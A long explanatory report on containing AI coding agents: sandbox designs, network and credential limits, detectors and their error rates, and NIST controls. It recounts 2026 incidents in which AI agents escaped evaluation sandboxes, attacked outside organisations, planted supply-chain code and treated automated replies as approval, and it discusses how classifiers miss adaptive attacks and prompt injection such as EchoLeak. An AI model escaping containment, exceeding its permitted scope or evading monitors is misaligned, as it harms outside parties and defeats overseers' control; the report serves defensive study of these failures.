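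A *small virtual machine*, or microVM, is a simulated computer with its own kernel and only a few simulated devices, such as a disk and a network card. Amazon's Firecracker is one program that creates them. A script that takes over the kernel inside a microVM still has to get past the *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines with help from the processor. A hypervisor that offers so few devices exposes much less to attack than a full kernel does. But each microVM needs memory for its own kernel and takes longer to start than a container.

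| Sandbox | Shared with the host | What the office must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | Kernel, and any files the limits leave open | Host kernel, completeness of the limits | Careful configuration |
| Container | Kernel | Host kernel, container software | Upkeep of the container's contents |
| User-space kernel | Kernel, through a limited set of requests | User-space kernel, host kernel for those requests | Slower system calls, some incompatible software |
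| Small virtual machine | Processor and hypervisor | Hypervisor, simulated devices, the processor's own separation | Memory and start-up time |

The delay depends on the script. A script that mostly does arithmetic runs at about the same speed in all four, but one that opens thousands of small files may not. At the 1.9 milliseconds per file operation that Hempel and colleagues measured for Kairos, a script with 5,000 file operations would take nearly ten seconds longer. That wouldn't matter for a weekly pump report, but it might bother a programmer whose agent searches a large code base all day.

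The table ranks the designs from weaker to stronger by how much each exposes to an attacker, not by a measured rate of escapes by agents. Research on agents has concentrated on attacks. Hossain and colleagues counted 3.9 papers on attacks for each paper on defences, and the seven open problems they list centre on containment. An operator can also combine designs, for instance by running a container inside a small virtual machine, so that a flaw in one kernel doesn't expose the host.

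### Networks, credentials and storage

A sandbox with an open network connection may protect the host, but it does not protect the other computers that a script can contact. The office therefore has to treat network access, passwords and storage as parts of the same boundary.

The strictest network limit is to give the virtual machine no network card. If scripts need network access, a proxy outside the sandbox can block connections to any destination not on an allowlist. The scripts must not be able to change that list.

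An allowlist can still leave an indirect route. Write x → y if x can get y to act on its behalf. A sandbox S can then reach every y at the end of a chain:

S → a → b → … → y

Suppose an office blocks all direct connections from a sandbox to the internet but lets scripts inside it download Python libraries from an internal package store. If a script can make the store fetch something from outside, it can reach the internet through the store even though the sandbox's firewall rule is correct. To find out what a script can reach, the office has to check every service the sandbox can contact, then everything those services can contact. A flaw in one of these services can also open a connection that nobody intended.

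A *credential* is a password, key or token that proves its holder may use a service. A script that reads a credential can do whatever the credential permits until it expires, possibly from another computer. The office could give the agent a token that only permits reading pump records and expires after ten minutes. If the agent used the engineer's own password instead, a script could steal it and use it to edit records, perhaps for months.

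Narrowly limiting what a token permits matters more than making it expire quickly, because an automated thief can copy every pump record before a ten-minute token expires. Keeping the token out of the sandbox altogether is better still. The proxy can add it to permitted requests on their way out, so no script ever holds it. Each agent also needs its own token. If forty agents share one, the service's log can't show which of them made a request, and the office can't cut off one agent without cutting off the rest.

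Access to storage should be limited too. A read-only copy of last night's records protects the originals if a program outside the sandbox enforces the restriction. Otherwise, a script that gains administrator rights inside the virtual machine could turn writing back on. The office should also delete the machine after each task. If it reuses the machine, a hostile script can leave a file for the next one to load, and scripts no longer all start under the same conditions.

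### What the maintenance agent can still do

Under its original policy, the agent has no network access and may write only to the report folder. The office could enforce that policy as follows:

1. Each question gets a new small virtual machine with no network card and no credentials.
2. The machine receives a read-only copy of the pump records, without the restricted records of the accident investigation.
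3. Scripts can create files in the report folder, up to one gigabyte in total, but can't change or delete older reports.
4. The machine stops after ten minutes, and the host deletes it.

The agent runtime stays outside. It passes scripts in and takes their output back to the model. A script that sends records to an outside server now fails for want of a connection, as does one that tries to correct an inspection date. Several kinds of harm remain possible, all through channels that the office opened on purpose:

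- The report may be wrong. A script might leave out the aircraft with the worst pumps, by mistake or because a hostile remark in a record led the agent to do so.
- A script can copy a mechanic's confidential remarks into a report that more people may read.
- Whatever a script prints goes back to the model, and so perhaps to a vendor's servers.
- A report may contain text that another agent, with wider access, later reads and treats as an instruction.
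- A script can save a file that some other system later runs.

The last of these can undo the rest of the boundary. The nightly chart job, for instance, runs Python files from the report folder and may have network access. Let Rₐ be the set of actions open to the agent's scripts and Rⱼ the set open to the nightly job. If the job runs a file that the agent wrote, the agent's code has the use of both:

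effective reach = Rₐ ∪ Rⱼ

The original limit therefore holds only if the job can do nothing that the agent can't, that is, if Rⱼ ⊆ Rₐ.

Marking the report folder as non-executable wouldn't stop the nightly job. That setting tells the operating system not to start programs stored in the folder, but the operating system would again treat the agent's file as data that Python reads.

A better remedy is to have the job load code only from a folder that the agent can't write to. If the job needs to run files from the agent, it should run them in a sandbox at least as strict as the agent's. The office can also restrict what leaves the sandbox, for example to plain-text tables and images in a fixed format. Spreadsheets can contain macros and web pages can contain scripts, so an engineer who opens a report in either format may run the agent's code on their own computer.

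The same problem is harder for software teams because they want a build server to run what a coding agent writes, and that server often holds credentials for publishing software. Tests can run in a sandbox without those credentials, and a person can review the code before a separate system publishes it. But the sandbox doesn't limit what the code can reach once other organisations install it.

### Barriers that failed in 2026

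In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to attack computers broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, each run had its own container without direct internet access. Containers could get software packages through an internal service, which OpenAI relied on to keep them off the public internet. Flaws in that service let the agents reach the internet through it.

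On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine beneath their containers. When one of them tried to connect to the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and the agent reached the internet through the shared service instead. Ten days later, agents crossed from a container to its host through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. The main risk of sharing a kernel is that a flaw in it allows this kind of escape.

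The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, 11 days after the agents reached the internet, OpenAI received the alert that started its investigation. It found the link to Hugging Face the next day.

An earlier sign came around 26 May, when a team at OpenAI saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert pointed to the same kind of evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, repaired the known faults, removed the shared credential from new workloads and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents got out the next day through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the report describes several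 warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI has since required high-risk code to run in virtual-machine sandboxes. It has also set two independent limits on their network access, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding computer cluster, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services they can contact. This design addresses each of the failures above. It also assumes that single layers will fail, which seems right given that the July repairs lasted one day.

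Another network limit at OpenAI failed on 20 September. The company had relied on a filter that controls which domain names a computer can look up. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past the filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and had reported the failure by 25 September.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a simpler failure. The company believed that the test machines of an outside partner, Irregular, had no internet access, and told its models so. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected, and there was no network isolation for the models to break. In six runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

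Anthropic took much longer than OpenAI to discover its incidents. The earliest date from April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July, at least 85 days later, by reviewing 141,006 past runs. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had noticed the incidents.

In one of these cases of delayed execution, an agent published a file of code that stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems downloaded and ran it, including a security company's malware scanner. Shutting down the agent's own machine during that hour would not have removed the copies already downloaded.

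In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files, so the portal's access limits failed. The agent got in on 18 June. The government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September, though OpenAI may have discovered the access earlier.

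Operators can look for such failures before they cause harm. Anthropic writes that carefully checking every internet path before the evaluations began would have helped to reveal its problem sooner. The maintenance office could start each virtual machine with a short test that tries to contact several outside addresses, and let the agent begin only if every attempt fails. This test would have detected an open connection like the one at Anthropic's partner. It would probably have missed the failure at OpenAI, where the direct route was closed. To find an indirect route, a person or another agent has to make a serious attempt to break through the boundary, and OpenAI is now developing tools that use its own models to do this.

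### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had an incident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to break into a simulated network. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

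AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems in virtual machines, but had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions similar to those of a human attacker. It wrongly assumed that the agents would not use this access against outsiders. OpenAI, one of whose models took part, adds that the instructions named the networks in scope but did not tell the agents how they could and couldn't use the open internet.

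The unsanctioned activity ran from 25 to 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the activity began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. According to the institute, only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome in several cases.

No agent tried to escape from AISI's virtual machines, so the fact that none did is weak evidence of how strong the machines are. The agents already had the internet access they needed. The programmer Willison was surprised that AISI ran them without any network sandboxing. AISI says that it uses finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It has concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", and will now require a justification for internet access each time.

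Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent trials. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which also left public instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The figures show that such behaviour happens under these conditions, but they are a poor basis for comparing the two models or predicting how often it will happen elsewhere.

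In a later experiment that used only simulated targets, AISI tested whether agents would carry out a *supply-chain attack*, which plants harmful code in software that other people later install or run. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, and the targets were outside the test's scope. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security. AISI published the result on 28 September.

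Clearer instructions helped only partly. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often requested permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An operator who wants a real approval step therefore needs the runtime to block the action until a person approves it.

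In all these runs, the institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests and actions in the products. The results show a need for containment, because some models without those safeguards will go outside their limits when nothing stops them, but they do not show how many attempts a given sandbox or network limit would have blocked. AISI stresses that the simulated result is also limited because a model may notice signs of a simulation and behave differently than it would with real targets.

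AISI also tested what an agent could do to an internal network in late 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted weakness. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network's research section in every completed run, with a median time of 15.4 hours for the newer model, while GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over. The safeguards were off again, and no security team was on duty to respond.

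Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials or internet access. The result therefore applies to an attacker who already has some internal access. It gives the maintenance office a reason not to connect the agent's sandbox to the internal network on the assumption that the other machines there are secure enough on their own. The error also shows that even testing specialists can make mistakes in a network boundary they built for the purpose.

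### From test environments to products

All these incidents and tests took place in evaluation or training environments. Evaluators switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do at its worst, and they often set tasks that call for attacks on computers, so isolation has to provide most of the protection. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in. Those tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another over a channel they had improvised. An agent that can't finish its task by the permitted route seems more likely to look for another, so badly designed tasks may lead to more attempts to get past the isolation.

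Products on sale also have standing instructions to the model, classifiers and often an approval step. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the runtime and standing instructions of its commercial coding agent. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. Anthropic likewise says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened in its three incidents. Both companies were assessing their own products and already knew about the failures. AISI, which has no product to sell, reported in its account of the July runs that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

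The rates from the tests therefore don't carry over to an office that uses a commercial agent for pump reports. Such an agent also has access to real records, working credentials and colleagues who trust its files, which a test machine shouldn't have. It can do harm with these without escaping from anything. Chhabra and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in mid-2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. Stronger isolation from the host computer would not have helped, because Copilot already had permission to read the data.

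## Detectors that estimate risk, and what testing can show

To block harmful uses of a permission, as in the EchoLeak case, while still allowing ordinary ones, an operator needs a *detector*, a program that estimates whether an action is harmful. Most detectors for agents are either classifiers trained on labelled examples or general language models with instructions on what to look for.

Detectors can use evidence that a file-access monitor doesn't receive. Such a monitor could not distinguish Monday's authorised change to an inspection date from Tuesday's unauthorised one, but a language model that also receives the engineer's requests can, because only Monday's request mentions a correction.

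### From a score to a block

Suppose the maintenance office puts a detector between the agent and the Python interpreter. On Tuesday, the agent submits "pumps.py" with the eight extra lines.

1. The runtime holds the tool call and assembles the detector's input x, which might include the engineer's request, the agent's earlier actions, the script and the criteria for judging it.
2. The detector turns this input into a score f(x), for instance between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that harm is more likely. Here the score is 0.91.
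3. The runtime compares the score with a *threshold* θ and blocks the script if f(x) ≥ θ. A threshold of 0.8 blocks this script, while a threshold of 0.95 lets it run.
4. After a block, the runtime returns a refusal to the agent or asks a person to decide.

A simple classifier computes the score from features such as the tools an agent has called and the length of its run, using weights learned from examples. A language model can return a verdict such as "block" instead of a score. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, also derived a score from a language model by measuring the probability it assigned to concluding "true".

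Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also blocks more harmless ones. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) calls the two error probabilities *false alarm risk* and *missed detection risk*, and calculates them for a whole sequence of steps. Small error rates add up over a sequence. If a detector flags 0.5% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, 63% of harmless runs with 200 actions will contain at least one false alarm.

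The score is an estimate. A score of 0.91 can be taken to mean that 91% of such scripts are harmful only if somebody has confirmed this on the office's own scripts. The detector may also have been trained on examples unlike the office's work, and the engineer may not have put everything they meant into the request.

### Inside a deployed classifier

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and tool outputs because they can contain injected instructions. In the maintenance office, the classifier would receive the engineer's question and the script but not a hostile remark in a record. It could still detect that the engineer hadn't asked for a new inspection date.

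The classifier doesn't see tool outputs, so if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up. When Anthropic included the agent's explanations and the tool outputs, the classifier became worse at recognising overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

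The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, outputs yes or no. If it flags an action, the model evaluates the same input again, reasoning step by step before it outputs a decision. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together flagged 0.4%. However, adding the second stage raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

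The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The sample wasn't random, because Anthropic took the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. That leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

### When harmful actions are rare

Suppose a large company's agents take one million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of harmful actions and flags 0.5% of harmless ones. On an average day, the results are:

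| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | about 5,000 | about 994,990 | 999,990 |

Only about one alarm in 530 is real, and the detector misses one harmful action every two days. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, the company needs about 21 people working eight-hour days to check them all. So many false alarms are likely to cause the same fatigue that permission prompts do.

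The share of alarms that are real is called *precision*. If π is the share of actions that are harmful, c the share of harmful actions caught and a the share of harmless actions flagged, then:

precision = πc / (πc + (1 − π)a)

An alarm from this detector raises the chance that an action is harmful from one in 100,000 to about one in 530. Most alarms are still false because harmful actions are so rare. Even if the detector caught every harmful action, only one alarm in 501 would be real. For half the alarms to be real at its current catch rate, the detector could flag only about one harmless action in 105,000.

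Published tests can hide this problem because attacks make up so much of their data. Abbasi and colleagues audited 11 evaluations of detectors for agents and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share. The researchers then tested several detectors of their own, one of which caught 77.1% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the others. In their test set, where about half the sessions were hijacked, roughly four in five of that detector's alarms would be real. If only 2% of sessions were hijacked, 7.6% of its alarms would be real.

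Precision also depends on the kind of harmless sessions the detector has to classify. With the same detector and the same 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were difficult cases. A vendor who quotes a precision figure should therefore state the attack rate and the kind of harmless activity used to calculate it.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends choosing a threshold based on how many alerts staff can handle. The precision of its detector for failed runs would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did.

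### Adding a second detector

If a company uses two detectors that each miss 5% of harmful actions, the pair will miss 0.25% (5% × 5%) only if their errors are independent. If both detectors miss exactly the same actions, the pair still misses 5%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates and ρ the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide:

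joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two detectors each miss 5% of cases and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss the same case 0.25% + ρ × 4.75% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, this joint miss rate is about 2.6%, roughly ten times the 0.25% the company expected.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the correlation between detectors' errors on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a detector should block. Two language models each missed 10.5% of these 560 actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. The second model caught only about half of the actions the first missed.

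Combining a language model with a set of 174 text patterns worked much better. The patterns alone missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and the model alone missed 10.5%, but only 1.3% were missed by both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. The patterns match fixed text, so they don't share the models' errors of judgement. But the patterns' developers had used much of this test data to tune or correct them. On test data from outside their usual domain, the patterns missed more than half of the harmful actions.

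Yang also found that improving one detector may not improve a combination. Adding a pack of rules for cloud services cut the patterns' miss rate by a fifth, but every combination of three language models already caught the additional actions these rules detected. Yang couldn't establish how much of the overlap between models came from some actions being hard for any detector to judge, and estimates ranged from 32% to 62%. No attacker adapted to the detectors in these tests. The miss rates above also count an action as caught if a detector refers it to a person, which assumes that the person decides correctly.

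Unlike misses, false alarms add up when either detector can block an action. Two detectors that each flag 0.5% of harmless actions could together flag up to 1%, or as many as 10,000 false alarms a day for the company in the example.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a detector catches every harmful action in a test of 1,000. Its true miss rate p may still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of the range that the test leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

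(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a detector misses nothing in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 0.3%. If the true miss rate were higher than that, testers would see no misses less than one time in 20. To support a claim that the detector misses at most one harmful action in a million, they would need about three million trials without a miss.

A company whose agents attempt ten harmful actions a day would need more than 800 years to collect three million real examples, so it would have to use artificial ones, which may differ from what its agents do. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, concludes that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that such software needs. It adds that combining separately written versions of the software doesn't solve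 this, because experiments can't show that the versions fail independently at such low rates. Littlewood likewise writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

The 3/n bound also requires the trials to resemble real use. When Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark of hijacked agents and tested them on another, the detectors ranked sessions no better than chance. A detector based on word frequencies was almost perfect when trained and tested on the second benchmark. But five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of that benchmark's hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones, so a detector could score that well by learning the phrases without learning how hijacked agents behave.

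Finally, the detector in use has to be the one the testers examined. In Yang's experiment, one of the language models was not the requested version in 50 of 112 batches. Yang noticed because the software recorded the version for every call. An operator who rents a detector from a vendor needs the same record, since each new version weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

### Attackers who adapt

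A test measures an average. If D(x) is the share of attack x in the test and m(x) is the chance that the detector misses it, then:

measured miss rate = the sum of D(x)m(x) over all attacks x

An attacker can ignore those proportions and look for the x with the highest m(x), which the test does not bound. Suppose a detector always misses one wording, which makes up one in 10,000 of the attacks that testers draw from, and catches everything else. A test of 1,000 random attacks then has about a 90% chance of finding no misses. An attacker who finds that wording can use it every time, and each refusal may help them find it.

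In *adaptive testing*, the testers know how the defence works and revise their attacks after each failure. Chhabra and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks succeeded 50% of the time against eight defences designed to stop indirect prompt injection. If skilled testers find no successful attack, that is better evidence that the defence works than if it had only blocked a fixed list of attacks. It doesn't justify a bound of 3/n, however, because the attempts aren't a random sample of the attacks that real attackers will use. The result also depends on the testers' time, skill and computing power, so a report on an adaptive test should state these.

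### Tests of deployed detectors

Several groups have tested auto mode's classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used requests that left the target, extent or risk of the work unclear. Anthropic also commissioned two outside companies to test it. Apollo Research planted artificial attacks in records of real coding sessions, and Trajectory Labs tried to hijack working agents through prompt injection. Anthropic improved auto mode between some of these tests, so the table doesn't compare identical versions.

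| Test | Size | Harmful actions or attacks that got through | Did the attacks adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: overeager actions from real sessions | 52 actions | 17% | No attacker |
| Anthropic: artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 attempts | 5.7% | No |
| Ji and colleagues: unclear requests | 253 actions, some of them authorised | 81.0% | No attacker |
| Apollo Research: planted attacks | Not published | 12% before repairs, 7% after | Not to the repaired version |
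| Trajectory Labs: prompt injection | 720 attempts | 0% | Only to an older model |

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, and they say their 81.0% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% because the workloads were different. Part of the difference arises because the classifier never receives file edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions. When a command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same result by editing a file. But among the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and flagged 31.9% of the harmless ones. An operator whose staff write vague requests should expect worse results than Anthropic's.

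In the Apollo test, Anthropic repaired the classifier using attacks that Apollo had shared, and Apollo then reran a separate set that Anthropic had never received. The repaired classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is good evidence that the repairs work beyond the shared examples, but it doesn't show how the classifier would perform against attackers who had studied the repaired version.

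Trajectory Labs found no successful attacks, but this result is weaker evidence than it appears. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each. The 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but about 4% if the ten runs of each scenario always ended the same way, which would leave only 72 independent trials. Also, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded with auto mode switched off, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop, and the test is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness.

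Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models in the results. Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that later that month a researcher published an attack that succeeded in most runs, though the number of runs was small.

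Abbasi and colleagues tested a second released detector, AlignmentCheck, from Meta's LlamaFirewall package. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. With an open-weight model as the judge, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks. At those rates, if 2% of sessions were hijacked, fewer than one in ten flagged sessions would be real hijackings.

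With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, AlignmentCheck flagged 3.8% of harmless AgentDojo sessions, but 31.3% of sessions without a successful hijacking on the other benchmark. The choice of model and the choice of test data can each change the number of false alarms severalfold. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on recorded sessions, without LlamaFirewall's other layer or an attacker who adapted to it, so the results don't describe the whole package in use.

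### The case for imperfect detectors

Developers reply that imperfect detectors can still be useful. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement over skipping permission checks entirely, which many users choose to do. In the example of one million daily actions, a detector that catches 95% of harmful actions reduces the number that succeed from ten a day to one every two days. No other control discussed so far would achieve this for actions that the agent has permission to take and whose harm depends on their purpose.

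How much this reduction is worth depends on the damage a single miss can do. Let N be the number of harmful attempts per day, m the miss rate and L the largest loss that isolation permits from one action. Then:

expected daily loss ≤ N × m × L

With ten attempts a day and a miss rate of 5%, the expected daily loss is at most half of L. If the sandbox limits the damage to a wrong report that takes an hour to redo, the company loses no more than half an hour a day on average. The same detector could allow a leak every two days on average if one action can publish every maintenance record. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns against skipping permission checks outside isolated environments, where nothing else limits the damage.

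The two kinds of control work well together because they fail for different reasons. For example, text that misleads a language model doesn't open a closed network connection. A detector can also warn the office that an agent is behaving strangely inside its sandbox before the agent finds a flaw in the sandbox's boundary.

The calculation assumes that a blocked agent gives up, but agents often try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14% over three attempts and 64% over 20. Anthropic's auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is present. A limit like this is simple to add to any agent runtime, and it stops an attacker from using unlimited refusals to learn what the detector misses.

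Anthropic has added "hard denies" for the most damaging actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server. The classifier should never approve these actions, even if the user asks for them, but it still has to recognise when a particular script sends secrets out.

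## Standards for civilian government systems

Federal law requires US civilian agencies to choose security controls, have someone assess them, and get a senior official to accept the remaining risk, so an agency can't informally decide that a sandbox or detector is good enough. The controls come from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current revision dates from 2020, before AI agents that write and run their own programs were in common use.

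### How a catalogue entry becomes a requirement

The catalogue has more than a thousand entries. Each control has a code, such as CM-7, and many have numbered enhancements, such as CM-7(5). Controls often contain blanks, which the agency fills in with its own list, role or time limit.

Suppose the maintenance office belongs to a civilian agency that operates its own aircraft. Before the agent goes into use, the agency does the following:

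1. It rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could cause as low, moderate or high. A false inspection date could endanger an aircraft, so the agency would probably rate integrity as high. The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system.
2. It takes NIST's standard set of controls for that level, called a *baseline*, and tailors it by adding controls, dropping those that don't apply and filling in the blanks.
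3. It puts the controls in place and describes them in a security plan.
4. An assessor reads the documents, interviews staff and runs tests, then records whether the system meets each part of each control.
5. A senior official reads the plan, the assessor's report and a list of unrepaired weaknesses. If the official accepts the risk, they sign an *authorization to operate*, which may carry conditions or an end date.
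6. The agency keeps checking the controls and repeats parts of the process after significant changes.

The authorization records a decision about risk, so it does not prove that every control works. An official may sign it despite faults the assessor found, if the agency needs the system and has a plan to fix them.

A *control overlay* does much of the tailoring in advance for one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and guidance produced by tailoring a baseline. An overlay for coding agents could add controls that the baselines leave out and fill in blanks that each agency would otherwise fill in itself. It would bind an agency only if the agency adopted it or someone with authority over the agency required it. NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as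 few" of the suggestions as suit them.

### Controls that already apply to code execution

Several controls in the catalogue limit which code may run, but the ones that best fit code written by an agent are missing from all three baselines.

| Control | What it requires | Baselines | Fit with generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-7(5) | Only programs on a list may run | Moderate, high | Poor, if the list names only the interpreter |
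| CM-7(6) | User-installed software that the agency names runs in a confined environment with limited privileges | None | Good, if the agency applies it to the interpreter |
| CM-7(7) | Binary or machine-executable code with little or no warranty, or without source code, runs only in a confined environment and with explicit approval | None | Partial |
| CM-14 | Components that the agency names need an approved signature before installation | None | Poor for scripts, good for the runtime and libraries |
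| SC-18 | The agency defines acceptable mobile code, and authorises, monitors and controls its use | Moderate, high | Depends on where the model runs |
| SC-18(5) | Permitted mobile code runs only in a confined virtual machine | None | Good where SC-18 applies |
| SI-4 | The agency monitors the system for attacks, unauthorised connections and unauthorised use | All | Good for detection |
| AC-25 | A reference monitor enforces access policies that the agency names | None | Good, but hard to build |

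CM-7(5), the allowlisting control, relies on programs changing slowly enough for someone to keep a list. An assessor checks that the list exists, that the system blocks everything else, and that staff review the list as often as the agency promised. If the list includes Python, the maintenance agent passes all three checks, whatever its scripts do. Under the control's guidance, an agency may authorise software at several levels, including scripts, but most agencies would probably list the interpreter to avoid approving every new script.

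CM-7(7) comes closer, because it combines isolation with approval by a named role. However, it was written for compiled programs from outside suppliers. A Python script is source code, so the condition about missing source code doesn't apply. A language model's output comes without a warranty, but an agency could argue that a text file isn't "machine-executable". The control also doesn't specify whether the named role approves each program or a whole class of them. Approving each script would bring back the fatigue that Anthropic's experiment measured.

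CM-14 works for parts of an agent that change only occasionally, such as the agent runtime, the Python interpreter and its libraries. A signature on a generated script would prove only where the script came from.

SC-18 concerns *mobile code*, which the catalogue describes as code that can travel across a network and run on a remote system. NIST's examples, such as JavaScript, come mostly from web pages and documents. A script fits this description if a model writes it on a vendor's servers and it runs on an agency's computer, but the same script arguably falls outside it if the model runs on the same machine as the interpreter. The danger is the same in both cases, so an overlay should state that generated code always counts as mobile code.

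Every federal system needs SI-4, the system monitoring control, which requires the agency to detect and identify misuse but not to stop it. An agency could meet this requirement with a monitor that reports a theft after the stolen record has left the system. An optional enhancement adds automatic action against suspicious events, but this may also come too late.

AC-25 repeats the three requirements that Anderson set for the reference monitor in 1972. A language model that reviews actions can't meet them. The control applies whether a person or a model wrote the code. The agency specifies which access policies the monitor must enforce, for example on "all file writes, program starts and network connections by code that the agent wrote".

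### What NIST had finished by December 2026

NIST has several projects on AI agents but has finished few texts. Its newer pages call an ordinary AI agent an "SI agent" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence".

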